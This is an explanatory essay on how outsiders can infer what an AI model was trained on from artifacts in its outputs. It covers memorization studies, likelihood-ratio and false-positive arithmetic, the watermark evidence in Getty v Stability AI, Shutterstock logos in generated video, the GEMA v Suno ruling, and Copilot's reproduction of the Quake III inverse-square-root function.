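# Inferring undisclosed training data from artifacts in model outputs

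## What leaks from a model, and when it counts as evidence

Companies that build large AI models rarely say in detail what they trained them on. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for example, accompanies two language models whose parameters anyone can download. It reports that the larger model has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters, and that its training took 2.1 million hours of processor time. Its description of the pretraining data is only a few sentences long and names no website, book collection or licensed archive. The dataset is text-only, contains trillions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), and focuses on STEM, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI filtered it for harmful content, and the model's knowledge stops at June 2024.

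Laws have only begun to require more disclosure about training data, so outsiders mostly have to infer what a model was trained on from what it produces. Occasionally, a model's output or a file released with the model has a feature that is best explained by the training data. Such a feature is a leaked artifact. A famous example is Getty's watermark on a generated picture. How much an artifact proves depends on how models retain their training data, what exactly the accuser claims, and what else could have produced the artifact.

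### Why a model retains some texts and not others

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, with a fixed procedure for combining them. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, software runs passages through the model, checks the probability the model gave to each token that follows, and adjusts the weights so that this token gets a slightly higher probability next time. The loss is the penalty for giving the true token a low probability. This long first stage is called pretraining. Developers usually follow it with a smaller stage, post-training, on example conversations and problems. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

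Unlike a database, a model typically gives even its builders no way to locate a given text in its weights, as Lemley and Cooper (2026) stress in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. Most texts leave only a faint trace, and a model has little capacity to store more. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings, where only storage can reduce the loss, and found a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store under 4 gigabytes, while the training text of one recent model of that size takes up around 7 terabytes, nearly two thousand times as much. Lemley and Cooper rightly warn that the 3.6 figure comes from conditions far from commercial training, but the gap would still be large even if the estimate were well off.

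Memorization is the exception, in which the model stores enough of an item, or of a pattern repeated across items, to reproduce it. Repetition is the cause with the most evidence, according to the review of earlier work in *FictionalQA* (2025). *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested its effect in a controlled experiment, inserting book passages, biographies and benchmark questions into training data, each randomly assigned to appear between 0 and 256 times. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Memorization increased with the number of copies, but the same number of copies produced less of it in the larger corpus. The larger model memorized text after fewer copies. In ordinary web data, the heavily repeated texts are the famous ones. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, tested that model with 10,672 passages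 from Project Gutenberg. The model reproduced only 22 largely intact, all from canonical works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution.

When a text appears in training probably matters too, but the two experiments had conflicting results. In the *Hubble* runs, memorization of text that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while *Apertus* reports stronger memorization of passages inserted earlier.

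Models can also memorize text that appears only once in their training data. Morris and colleagues removed every duplicate from a set of mostly English text and found that the sequences with the rarest words were the most memorized. Their model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from a single token. This may be because general knowledge of English does not help predict such a text, so the loss falls only if the weights store it. Larger models also memorize text that appears only once. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined one model's unprompted outputs that copied at least 50 tokens in a row from its known training data. The opening of the copied stretch occurred a median of 25 times in that data, but in 18 percent of cases it occurred once.

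Leaks are therefore a skewed sample of the training data. They over-represent scripture, boilerplate and oddities, and an ordinary book may not leak at all. A lawsuit showed that Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was in the training data of Meta's Llama models. When Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the novel's opening sentences, it produced plausible pulp prose that was not the book's text. The same procedure had produced nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel.

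### Four claims that sound like one

People who find an artifact tend to say that the company "trained on my work". That can mean any of four things:

1. The training data contained this string.
2. The training data contained this document.
3. The developer took the document from this particular source.
4. The developer did so knowingly.

Each needs more evidence than the one above it.

To count as evidence, a string mainly needs to be long. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) puts the field's usual minimum at 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches can be coincidence. But a model can sometimes complete a 50-token string even if its training data contained no exact copy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token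 sequences that a model could finish word for word from the first half, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40 percent of them. When the deletion covered any stretch that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the figure fell to about 1 percent. Many of the sequences that could still be completed had near-duplicates that the filter had missed, and the rest were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. So a long, unpredictable match shows that the data contained the string or something very close to it, which is enough for most purposes.

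A model that reproduces text or details from a document may not have trained on the document itself, because other people quote, review, summarize and excerpt published work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, imagine a developer who removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books before training. The model would still assign a far higher probability to the name "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because the name appears often in Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages. The same objection applies to the writers who sued OpenAI on the ground that ChatGPT could summarize their books. To show that a model trained on a particular document, one needs several long passages from it in the model's output, preferably passages that nobody quotes. This is also harder than showing that the model trained on a whole collection,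 where many weak signals add up, as *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) found in its experiments.

The source of a text is even harder to identify, because the same book may be on a publisher's site, in a pirate library and in a dozen scraped datasets. A detail found in only one copy can help. The Harry Potter text that Lemley and Cooper extracted from Llama had American spelling, whereas the copy in Books3, a well-known collection of pirated ebooks, is the British edition. The spelling suggests that the training data included an American text, but it does not identify the site or file that text came from, or show that Books3 was absent.

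A model's output can't show what the developer knew about its training data, because a crawler can collect pages that no employee ever looks at. Evidence of that knowledge comes from emails, download logs, contracts and filter settings, which outsiders normally get only through a court or a leak.

The order applies only to evidence, not to what happened. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) considers a developer who paraphrases texts before training on them. This developer knowingly took the document, even though its exact wording was never in the training data.

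### Putting a number on an artifact

The likelihood ratio measures how far an observation should move opinion. It is the number of times more probable the observation is if the developer used the data than if not:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if used) / P(observation, if not used)

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose an investigator starts at odds of 1 to 4, or a 20 percent chance, that a developer used a certain archive. Two artifacts that look equally striking in a screenshot might change those odds by very different amounts. An artifact with a ratio of 100 raises them to 100 to 4, or about 96 percent. An artifact with a ratio of 2 raises them to only 2 to 4, or about 33 percent, so the developer still probably didn't use the archive.

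Measured ratios span this range. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them exactly for ten tokens. It did so for 7.54 percent of passages from its training data and about 1.84 percent of comparable passages from outside it. The ratio is about 4, which raises odds of 1 to 4 to about even. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) tests for marks that an owner plants in text before publishing it. In one setting, the test detects 73.4 percent of the models that trained on marked text and wrongly flags 1 percent of those that did not. A positive result in that setting has a ratio of 73.4, which raises odds of 1 to 4 to roughly 18 to 1.

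The same arithmetic explains why a failed attempt at extraction (getting a model to output its training data verbatim or nearly so) is such weak evidence. A negative result on the planted mark has a ratio of 0.266 to 0.99, or about 0.27, and lowers odds of 1 to 4 to about 1 to 15. A failure to complete ten tokens of Wikipedia has a ratio of about 0.94 and barely changes the odds, because the model fails on most of the passages it was trained on.

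The ratio's denominator is the difficult part. It assumes that the developer did not train on the data, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues make this precise with a thought experiment in which the developer gathers a dataset that includes the disputed item, then flips a coin to decide whether to drop that item before training. Under the null hypothesis, the item was dropped and everything else stayed the same. The false positive rate is how often a test would still report that the item was used. Measuring it directly would require retraining the model many times without the item, which no outsider can do for a commercial system.

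The usual substitute is a set of control texts that cannot have been in the data. Cooper and colleagues score the disputed text and N controls in the same way, for instance by how probable the model finds them, and compute

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

Claiming memorization only when p is at most 0.01 keeps the false positive rate at or below 1 percent, provided the controls are truly comparable. With fewer than 99 controls, p cannot be that low. Articles written after the model's training ended are a natural choice of controls, but Zhang and colleagues object that such articles mention later events and differ in topic, so a gap in scores may reflect only their dates. Cooper and colleagues concede that controls are matched on a best-effort basis.

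The probability that a developer used the data depends on the prior odds as well as the test result, so a positive result at a 1 percent false positive rate does not imply a 99 percent chance of use. If the prior odds were 1 to 1,000, a positive result on the planted-mark test would raise them only to about 1 to 14. Testing many candidates also produces more false positives. A publisher that tests 1,000 unused articles at a 1 percent false positive rate should expect ten.

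### What else could have produced it

Every rival explanation makes the artifact more probable under the null hypothesis, and so shrinks the ratio. Four kinds come up again and again.

The first explanations to rule out for a match are generalization and chance. A model can produce the value of 2 to the power of 100 because it has learned arithmetic, and it can produce a five-word phrase by chance because such phrases are common in English. The number of attempts matters as much as the length of the match. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate of an extraction as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs, so short prompts and long, unpredictable outputs make the best evidence.

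Copies elsewhere on the web are a different kind of alternative explanation, because they weaken the claims about the document and its source but not the claim about the string.

The text may also have arrived at run time, without ever being in the training data. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to use a browsing tool that fetches information from beyond their knowledge cutoff, and a retrieved passage looks the same in the output as a memorized one. Text can also come from the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator places before the conversation, or from the investigator's own prompt. When Cooper and colleagues asked a chat version of OLMo 2 to repeat passages back, it reproduced training and non-training text at equal rates. Few investigators would openly supply a passage and count its repetition as evidence, but a prompt that summarizes a page in the page's own phrases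 is a milder version of that mistake.

Finally, the training data may include another model's outputs, either because the developer trained on them deliberately (distillation) or because they are now common on the web. A stock phrase or a fact from a private document can then pass from the first model to the second, even if the second model's developer never held the original. Wei and colleagues found some support for this when they had one of OpenAI's models paraphrase their inserted biographies and trained new models on the paraphrases alone. Those models could still supply the personal details. The leak is just as real for the person in the biography, but it is weak evidence of where the developer got the data.

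### What an outsider can get at

How many of these rivals an investigator can rule out depends on access.

An investigator who has access only to a model's outputs sends prompts and reads the replies. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) presents a method for detecting the use of copyrighted datasets that works under this restriction. But the replies come from a product built around the model. Lemley and Cooper point out that a deployed system may filter outputs, so that a memorized passage never reaches the user. Browsing tools and hidden prompts can also put text in a reply that didn't come from the training data.

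Some interfaces also return token probabilities, which let an investigator score a text without waiting for the model to generate it, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Scoring can detect memorization that generation misses. In the *Hubble* models, Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in training already had a measurably lower loss, while tests of exact reproduction began to show an effect only at sixteen copies. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token stretch of a book could count as memorized at a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷, because comparable text from outside the training data scored lower still. That probability averages about 29 percent per token, which is high for unfamiliar prose, but at a billion attempts per second the passage would take about 30 billion years to appear once.

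Anyone with the open weights of a model such as gpt-oss can compute the probability of any text, train the model further, and read the vocabulary of its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. They can also run the model offline with no search tool or operator's prompt, which rules out both as sources of an artifact in its output. The model could still have learned the artifact from a copy elsewhere on the web rather than from the suspected source.

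When the training data is available, investigators can search it directly instead of inferring its contents from a model's outputs. The *Hubble* and OLMo datasets are public, so anyone can look up a string in them, though someone still has to decide how close a near-match must be to count. In most disputes, the court doesn't have this access. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* models this situation, with an accuser who can only query the system and a judge who never sees the training set. Even when the dataset is available, if it lacks records of where each file came from, it can establish what the developer trained on but leave open who supplied it and who knew.

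## Watermarks and other marks in generated images, video and music

Photo agencies print a visible watermark, usually their name, across the preview pictures on their websites to deter unpaid use and identify the owner. A watermark in a generated picture is the easiest leaked artifact to spot, because anyone can see it without tools or any access beyond the output. The fullest public record of what such marks prove comes from a lawsuit in London. Getty Images, which also owns the stock site iStock, sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judgment, *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Smith, 2025), devotes more than a hundred paragraphs to the marks in generated pictures.

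Smith had to decide whether each version of the model had produced a watermarked image for at least one user in the UK, because Getty's trade mark claim depended on it. The same evidence is relevant to what Stability trained the model on, and some of it matters much more for that question than it did in court.

### How a model learns a mark

Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. In training, the model learns to recover real pictures from noisy copies with the help of their captions. If many of the pictures have the same grey lettering across the middle, the model makes smaller errors when it puts grey lettering there. It can learn to do this without storing any of the pictures underneath.

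Getty's expert, Professor Farid, and Stability's, Professor Brox, agreed on almost all of this. In a joint statement they wrote that Stable Diffusion generates what appears to be a Getty watermark, often distorted, because it trained on images with that watermark. They thought the model probably had to see the mark on a diverse set of images with different captions, because if it had seen a single marked image many times, it would have memorized the whole image. Nobody knows how many marked images it takes. The experts cited a study by Carlini and colleagues in which diffusion models memorized whole images that had between 200 and 3,000 duplicates, but the experts could not say whether those figures hold for a watermark.

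A legible Getty mark is very strong evidence that the training data contained marked pictures, but it barely helps show whether any particular picture was included. A photographer who sees Getty's name across a generated footballer can't conclude that the model trained on her photograph of that footballer. According to the experts, the model learned the mark from many pictures, and it may have learned the footballer from others.

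How often the mark appears also depends on the prompt. The experts agreed that some prompts produce it very often and others hardly ever, which makes sense if the model has learned which kinds of pictures go with which kinds of captions. Suppose marked Getty pictures were 1 percent of a training set but 40 percent of the pictures captioned "news photo". A model that had learned these proportions would put the mark on about 40 percent of its "news photo" pictures and on very few others. The rate under one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the mark's share of the data. Smith noted that nobody at the trial had evidence of how the number of marked training images relates to the number of marked outputs.

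### What users and employees saw

Stability and its partners released the first public versions of Stable Diffusion, numbered 1.1 to 1.4, in August 2022, and users noticed marks in the images that same month. One Reddit user asked for "vector art" of a factory with carbon capture equipment on its smokestack. Of the four pictures the user got, one clearly had the iStock watermark and another seemed to. Vector art is digital drawing built from mathematical curves, and iStock carries a lot of it. In September, someone posted a notice on the model-sharing site Hugging Face warning Stability that any prompt containing "vector art" would very frequently produce a repeated iStock mark. In October, another user told Getty about a prompt that produced the mark in well over half of the images.

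Getty's own mark appeared with more ordinary prompts. One user of version 2.1 got it by asking for a photo of two girls hugging, and another by asking for a Japanese temple garden in blossom. The second user saw a grey stamp on about half the images and inferred that many of the training images came from Getty. Brox accepted that neither prompt had the features he would expect to make a mark more likely.

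Sightings like these show that the marks occurred but not how often, because people post the strange images rather than the normal ones. One Reddit user claimed to have made a "ridiculous amount" of images without seeing anything similar.

Reported sightings of watermarks also tend to be badly documented. Getty had collected 26 marked images, but it had the full prompt for only eight and the model version for only six. Smith refused to count one picture because its sender had complained about Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney together, and any of the three could have made it. Getty gave up another because the mark was too blurred. A third, supposedly from the later version SD XL, turned out to come from Stability's internal chat. Employees had made it with a model still in development, more than a month before XL's first public release. A user who wants a sighting to count as evidence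 should record the prompt, the exact model version and the settings when making the picture.

Stability's staff also saw watermarks. In July 2022, before the first release, a prompt engineer wrote that a Getty-like watermark showed up in architectural renderings "once every 20-25 instances". In February 2023 another employee reported clearly visible watermarks in samples from a model in training and added, "It's in half of the data so I think that's expected". Smith inferred that about half of the images in that dataset had watermarks of some kind. Around the same time, the support team told a customer that marks could appear because some of the training images probably had them. So for the early versions, the developer had confirmed the users' inference well before the trial.

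### Getty's experiments

Farid and Getty's solicitors then looked for marks by running several kinds of prompt through seven versions of the model. Some prompts were captions copied verbatim from Getty's websites, and some were the same captions reworded by ChatGPT. Ms Varty, a witness for Getty, invented the rest, using the phrases "news photo" or "vector art" in some and imitating Getty's house style for captions in others.

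The marked images that Getty relied on for the earlier versions were distributed as follows:

| Version | Verbatim captions | Reworded captions | Invented prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 1.3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 1.4 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| 2.0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2.1 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

The two later versions, XL and 1.6, produced no marks in 2,600 attempts with prompts designed to elicit them, but Getty got a few in separate experiments for its copyright claim. XL put a distorted mark on a picture of the actor Donald Glover, and 1.6 put marks on three pictures of the Gabba, a stadium in Brisbane. One of the three stadium prompts ended with "Getty Images stock photo".

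The pattern in the earlier versions is more informative than the counts. The iStock mark appeared only for "vector art", and only in versions 1.2 to 1.4, while "news photo" produced the Getty mark. A model trained on both agencies' captioned previews would produce this split, but random lettering would not. Getty also relied on captions for events that never happened, such as a victory by "Fred Smith of Brittingham Hotspur". No photograph of that match existed for the model to memorize, so if a mark appears under such a prompt, the caption's style must have triggered it.

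Brox called the experiments an "adversarial attack", which he did not mean as a criticism, and accepted them as "a proof of existence". They showed that some prompts produce marks, but they couldn't show how often marks appear, and Farid agreed. One reason is that Varty's only aim was to get marks, so she would have used a prompt that worked even if the picture was ugly or absurd. Another is that the table counts only successes, and calculating a rate also requires the number of attempts. The experts agreed that Getty's prompts probably overestimate how common marks are in general, since Getty's captions lead the model towards the kind of picture that had them. To measure the probability, Farid would have needed many more images per prompt and an enormous range of prompts.

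Using its own captions as prompts badly hurt Getty in court, because Smith found no evidence that real users paste them into Stable Diffusion. In a sample of 10,000 prompts that people had submitted to XL and 1.6, only one matched five or more words of a Getty caption: "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anybody might write. Smith therefore disregarded most of Getty's pictures and kept the ones generated from "news photo" and "vector art", phrases that users were known to type.

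This objection mostly doesn't apply to inferring training data. A text prompt, however contrived, can't supply the shape and placement of Getty's lettering, so the model must have learned them from pictures. The evidence is slightly weaker if the prompt names Getty, since the model might have learned the company's logo from elsewhere. Outputs generated from a starting image, which Stable Diffusion also allows, should be excluded because a mark in that image can carry over to the output.

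### What a run of zeros can show

Stability responded with its own experiments. It drew 1,000 prompts at random from DiffusionDB, a collection of images and prompts from users of the earliest versions, and used them to make 4,000 requests to each of versions 1.4, 2.1, XL and 1.6. None of the images had a mark. It then took 525 caption-like prompts that customers had typed into Getty's own image generator and made about 2,100 images with each of the four versions. Farid found one image among these with what might have been two very distorted marks, and no marks in the rest.

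A result of zero still allows the true rate to be above zero, and a simple calculation gives the limit. If each attempt independently has probability p of producing a mark, the chance of seeing none in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still has a 5 percent chance of giving no marks satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For Getty's 2,600 failed attempts on the later versions it gives 3/2,600, or about 0.12 percent. With 95 percent confidence, then, those prompts produce marks less than about once in 870 attempts. If Getty split the attempts evenly between XL and 1.6, there were only 1,300 for each, and the bound for each version taken alone is 0.23 percent.

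The calculation assumes independent attempts, but repeated runs of one prompt are not independent. Each run starts from different noise, so the pictures differ, but the experts agreed that the prompt largely determines whether marks are likely. A hundred clean pictures of a temple garden are therefore very little evidence about news photos, though they are good evidence about temple gardens. Suppose the 2,600 attempts had been 26 prompts with 100 runs each. In the extreme case where each prompt either always or never produces a mark, the investigator has made only 26 observations, and the upper bound on the share of prompts that produce marks is about 11 percent.

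Real cases lie somewhere between. Survey statisticians handle them with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In this formula, m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much more alike two runs of the same prompt are than two runs of different prompts. With m = 100 and even a modest ρ of 0.1, the 2,600 attempts are equivalent to about 240 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.12 to about 1.3 percent. For a fixed number of attempts, it is usually better to run many prompts a few times each than a few prompts many times.

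The choice of prompts matters at least as much as their number. Getty got no marks from XL or 1.6 in that experiment, but its other experiments got marks from both. Stability's test of version 1.4 is a stronger example, because 4,000 requests produced no watermarks even though Stability conceded that the 1.x versions produced them to a "non-trivial" extent. At the rate the prompt engineer had reported for architectural renderings, those requests would have produced at least 160. Brox agreed that the DiffusionDB test probably underestimates how common marks are, because that collection may lean towards artists, and thought a million samples would have been better.

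Stability's 4,000 requests produced no marked images. Treating the requests as independent gives an upper limit of 0.075 percent on the rate of marked images. An article in the evidence estimated that users of Stability's official channels made 2 million images a day, so the result is compatible with up to 1,500 marked images a day. Smith gave the experiment very little weight as a measure of probability, which seems right.

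Stability held much better evidence in the more than 243 million images that users had generated on its DreamStudio site. Its lawyers objected that moving them would take 472 hours and that storage would be incredibly expensive, and Getty dropped the request. A random sample of 10,000 images from each model version would have been enough to estimate directly how often marks appeared in real use or, if none appeared in the sample, to put an upper bound of 0.03 percent on the rate.

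For XL and 1.6, Smith relied instead on the lack of reports from users. Getty's staff and lawyers had searched Discord, Twitter and Reddit and found no watermarked image from either version after its release. Getty replied that people discard spoiled images without reporting them. That is surely true of most people, but it was just as true in 2022, when a few still posted about the earlier versions. The lack of reports is therefore some evidence that the later versions produced watermarks less often, although watermarks were probably also less of a novelty by late 2023.

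### The marks went away and the pictures stayed

Why did the later versions stop producing marks? One possibility is that Stability stopped training on Getty's pictures. The evidence points to filters.

From version 1.2 onwards, Stability's developers excluded training images that an automatic classifier rated more than 50 percent likely to have a watermark. The filter clearly missed some, since versions 1.2 to 2.1 still produced watermarks. The experts agreed that even the best filter leaves some watermarked images in the dataset.

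In early 2023, while Stability was developing XL, the team treated the marks as a reason to hold back the launch. An employee who compared two candidate models in March found that the older one was "making a watermark every other generation", while the newer one had not yet made any. The repair seems to have had a side effect, since a colleague linked a "watermark killer" in the system to furniture that kept appearing in pictures for no reason.

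When the picture from the unreleased model appeared in the internal chat with a Getty mark on it, an employee thought it was a fluke, "since they did remove Getty", and blamed "people copying Getty images to Pinterest". If that is right, removing an agency's pictures at the source does not remove the copies that other people have posted elsewhere, so a watermark is much more reliable evidence of who owns a picture than of where the crawler found it. A model could output Getty's mark even if the crawler never visited Getty's websites.

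Stability's admissions let outsiders check what the marks suggested, which is rarely possible. Stability accepted that "many" of Getty's copyright works, including at least some images from Getty's websites, were used to develop and train Stable Diffusion. It also accepted that LAION 2B-en, a public list of roughly 2 billion captioned web images, included approximately 12.3 million Getty assets, or about 0.6 percent of the list.

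Users who saw a mark in images from the early versions and inferred that the model had been trained on Getty pictures were right. Stability admitted that it had used one or more of the sample works in the case to train 1.4, the 2.x versions, all versions of XL, and 1.6. XL and 1.6 produced no marks in 2,600 attempts, so the lack of marks did not mean that Getty's pictures were absent from the training data.

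A watermark filter removes marked pictures from the training data and leaves unmarked ones. Getty licenses its photographs to newspapers, magazines and advertisers, who generally publish them without the watermark, so those copies would pass the filter. If a model was trained on filtered data, the absence of watermarks in its outputs is therefore weak evidence that it was not trained on Getty's photographs, much like a failed attempt to extract them.

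No one could have inferred the figure of 12.3 million from the outputs. It counts entries in a dataset that was filtered before training, so it is not the number of pictures that any version trained on. Partly for this reason, Smith declined to make a finding on the number. Getty itself argued only that it could not have been substantially fewer than millions.

### The ruling and the appeal

Getty won very little. Smith held that some iStock marks from the 1.x versions and some Getty marks from the 2.x versions infringed its trade marks, and called these findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Smith dismissed the remaining copyright claim, that the model is an "infringing copy" of Getty's works, because the model does not store those works. In a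 further ruling that December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith (2025) allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" and refused Stability permission to appeal on the trade marks. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Popple and Acton, of the law firm Taylor Wessing, expected a decision one to two months after the hearing. They also point out that the appeal can't settle whether Stable Diffusion stores copies of pictures, because Getty never alleged that it does. Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*, reported that a parallel case in the United States was still going on in December 2025.

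### Shutterstock's mark in generated video

The output of early video generators contained even clearer signs of their sources. In March 2023, a research lab at the Chinese company Alibaba released ModelScope, which turned a line of text into a distorted two-second clip. Many of the clips bore the logo of Shutterstock, another stock agency. Gizmodo wrote that the logo was "hinting" at the training data. New Atlas' *The beautiful, hilarious surrealism of early text-to-video AIs* captioned a clip of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti "a faint logo from Shutterstock revealing its source". Users in the Hugging Face discussion thread *how to remove that watermark!?* also suspected that Shutterstock was the source.

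They were right, as the developers' own paper confirms. OSAI Index's *ModelScopeT2V*, an entry in a catalogue that rates how open AI systems are, cites that paper for a list of three training datasets, including WebVid. WebVid-10M is a publicly known set of about 10 million preview clips scraped from Shutterstock. When Meta named it as training data for its Make-A-Video system in September 2022, the programmer Willison built a search engine that let anyone look through the clips (Willison 2022, *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos*).

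The Shutterstock logo correctly identified the owner of the footage, but it did not show how Alibaba's lab obtained it. Researchers had already collected the clips in a reusable dataset, so the lab did not need to scrape Shutterstock itself. Someone with only the logo as evidence could easily have blamed the wrong party for the scraping.

The mark was probably so much more common here than in Stable Diffusion because every clip in WebVid-10M has it. When only a minority of pictures have a Getty mark, the model can learn which captions go with it, but when every clip has the mark, no caption predicts its absence, and the model learns it as part of what a video looks like. *Make Pixels Dance* (2023), which describes the video generator PixelDance, reports that the marks on the WebVid clips led to a watermark in all generated videos.

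The PixelDance team also found an easy way to stop the watermark from appearing. After they added a second dataset, which made up only a modest proportion of the training data, PixelDance could produce videos without watermarks, provided the user's starting image had none either. The team called this result surprising. They had kept all 10 million watermarked Shutterstock clips in the training data, so PixelDance shows more clearly than Stable Diffusion XL that a model trained on watermarked data can produce output without watermarks. For Stable Diffusion XL, filters had removed an unknown number of pictures from the training data.

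Others removed the mark after the model was trained. Hugging Face hosts a version described as "Modelscope without the watermark", which someone made by training the original weights further on other footage, including a selection of music videos. A user in the discussion thread also reported removing the marks by custom training. Most of what such a model can do still comes from the Shutterstock clips, but its outputs no longer show the logo, so an investigator has to find out which model it was built from.

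*Swap Attention in Spatiotemporal Diffusions for Text-to-Video Generation* (2023), which introduces a large watermark-free video dataset, describes an attempt to erase the watermarks from WebVid clips before training. It reports that the generated videos had blurry patches where the original watermarks had been. The erasing software had left a smudge on every clip, and the model learned to reproduce it. Such a patch could also be evidence of the training data, but it is much weaker evidence than a watermark because it has no lettering and video models produce blur for many other reasons. Its position might make it persuasive. If the blur sits exactly where one agency prints its logo, in clip after clip with unrelated subjects, it is unlikely to be there by chance.

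The same reasoning applies to subtitles burned into generated video. Their position and typeface repeat across many videos, while the words change with every line, so a model would be more likely to learn that certain kinds of footage have lettering at the bottom than to learn any particular sentence. Such lettering would suggest that the training data included subtitled footage, but would not identify whose it was. A broadcaster's logo in a fixed corner, or a translator's credit with the same wording each time, would narrow down the source much further.

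### Music

The best-documented case in music relies on the songs themselves, because audio cannot carry a visible watermark. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, sued Suno, an American company whose system generates songs from short descriptions. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the Munich regional court considered six sample compositions and found for GEMA. The court held that Suno had scraped the songs from YouTube by getting around its download restrictions, and that the model had memorized them. Because people could extract the originals from the model, the court treated it as containing copies and compared it to the lossy compression of an MP3 file. Smith reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, though Getty had conceded in that case that the model did not contain copies.

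Unlike a watermark, a reproduced song identifies a particular work. It is no better than a watermark at identifying the source, so a finding that the song came from YouTube has to rely on evidence other than the tune.

The closest thing in music to a watermark is the producer's tag, a short recording of a name or catchphrase that some producers put near the start of their tracks. The same tag recurs in many songs with different descriptions, which is the kind of repetition the experts in the Getty case thought a model needs to reproduce a mark. A recognizable tag in a generated song would be good evidence that the training data included several of the producer's tracks, but little evidence that it included any particular one. It would also be poor evidence of where the developer got the tracks, because one producer's work appears on records by many artists and on every site that carries those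 records.

A prompt that tests for a producer tag should describe only the style and leave out the producer's name. A song generator can sing or speak whatever lyrics it receives, so a model that never trained on the producer's music may still repeat a name given in the prompt. Tests for image watermarks mostly avoid this problem. Even when the prompt omits the name, hearing it in the output is stronger evidence if the voice, effects and position in the track also match the producer's tag, because other artists may mention the same name in their lyrics.

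## Licence notices, stock phrases and copied errors in text and code

Text also carries marks that point to an owner or a kind of source. Programmers put a licence notice at the top of a file, subtitlers add a credit at the end of a film, and a bad scan can create a phrase that no author wrote. Models reproduce all of these. These marks are harder to interpret than Getty's logo in a picture, because people often copy words between documents and a user can put words into a model's answer by including them in the prompt.

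### The Quake function

Open-source licences let anyone reuse code on certain conditions. Permissive licences, such as MIT, mostly require the copier to keep the copyright notice. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also require anyone who distributes a program built from the code to release it under the same licence. The copyright notice is usually in a comment, which is text in a source file that the computer ignores.

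In July 2021 the programmer Armin Ronacher showed on Twitter that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code, could write out a famous function from the 1999 video game Quake III Arena. The function quickly estimates one divided by the square root of a number, using the constant 0x5F3759DF. The game's code is under the GPL. Copilot also produced a licence notice, but DeVault (2022), in *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering*, points out that it was the wrong one. It named a V. Petkov, who did not write the function, and its terms were much looser than the GPL's. DeVault, who founded a competitor of GitHub, concedes that Ronacher provoked the output with a suggestive prompt that included "float Q_".

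The prompt matters little here because it included the start of the function's name but not the constant. Eight hexadecimal digits allow about 4.3 billion values, and nearby values also work, so a model that derived the constant independently would probably have arrived at a different one. The training data must have contained the function. But programmers have quoted it in many projects, articles and forum posts, so we can't tell from the output whether GitHub took it from the game's own source code.

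The wrong licence has two possible explanations. Copilot may have generated a typical notice, token by token, and attached it to a famous function. Or somebody may have pasted the function into a file under their own notice, and the model learned the two together. The second is quite plausible. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) cites a warning from the makers of the Common Pile dataset that "license laundering", the redistribution of works under an incorrect licence, is common on the internet. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025) cites work by Katzy and colleagues, which found licence inconsistencies in every code dataset they examined, even though the datasets' creators had selected the code by its licence. An investigator could check by searching public code for a file that contains both the function and Petkov's name, which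 would be a much more specific lead than the game itself.

### Why a licence notice proves so little

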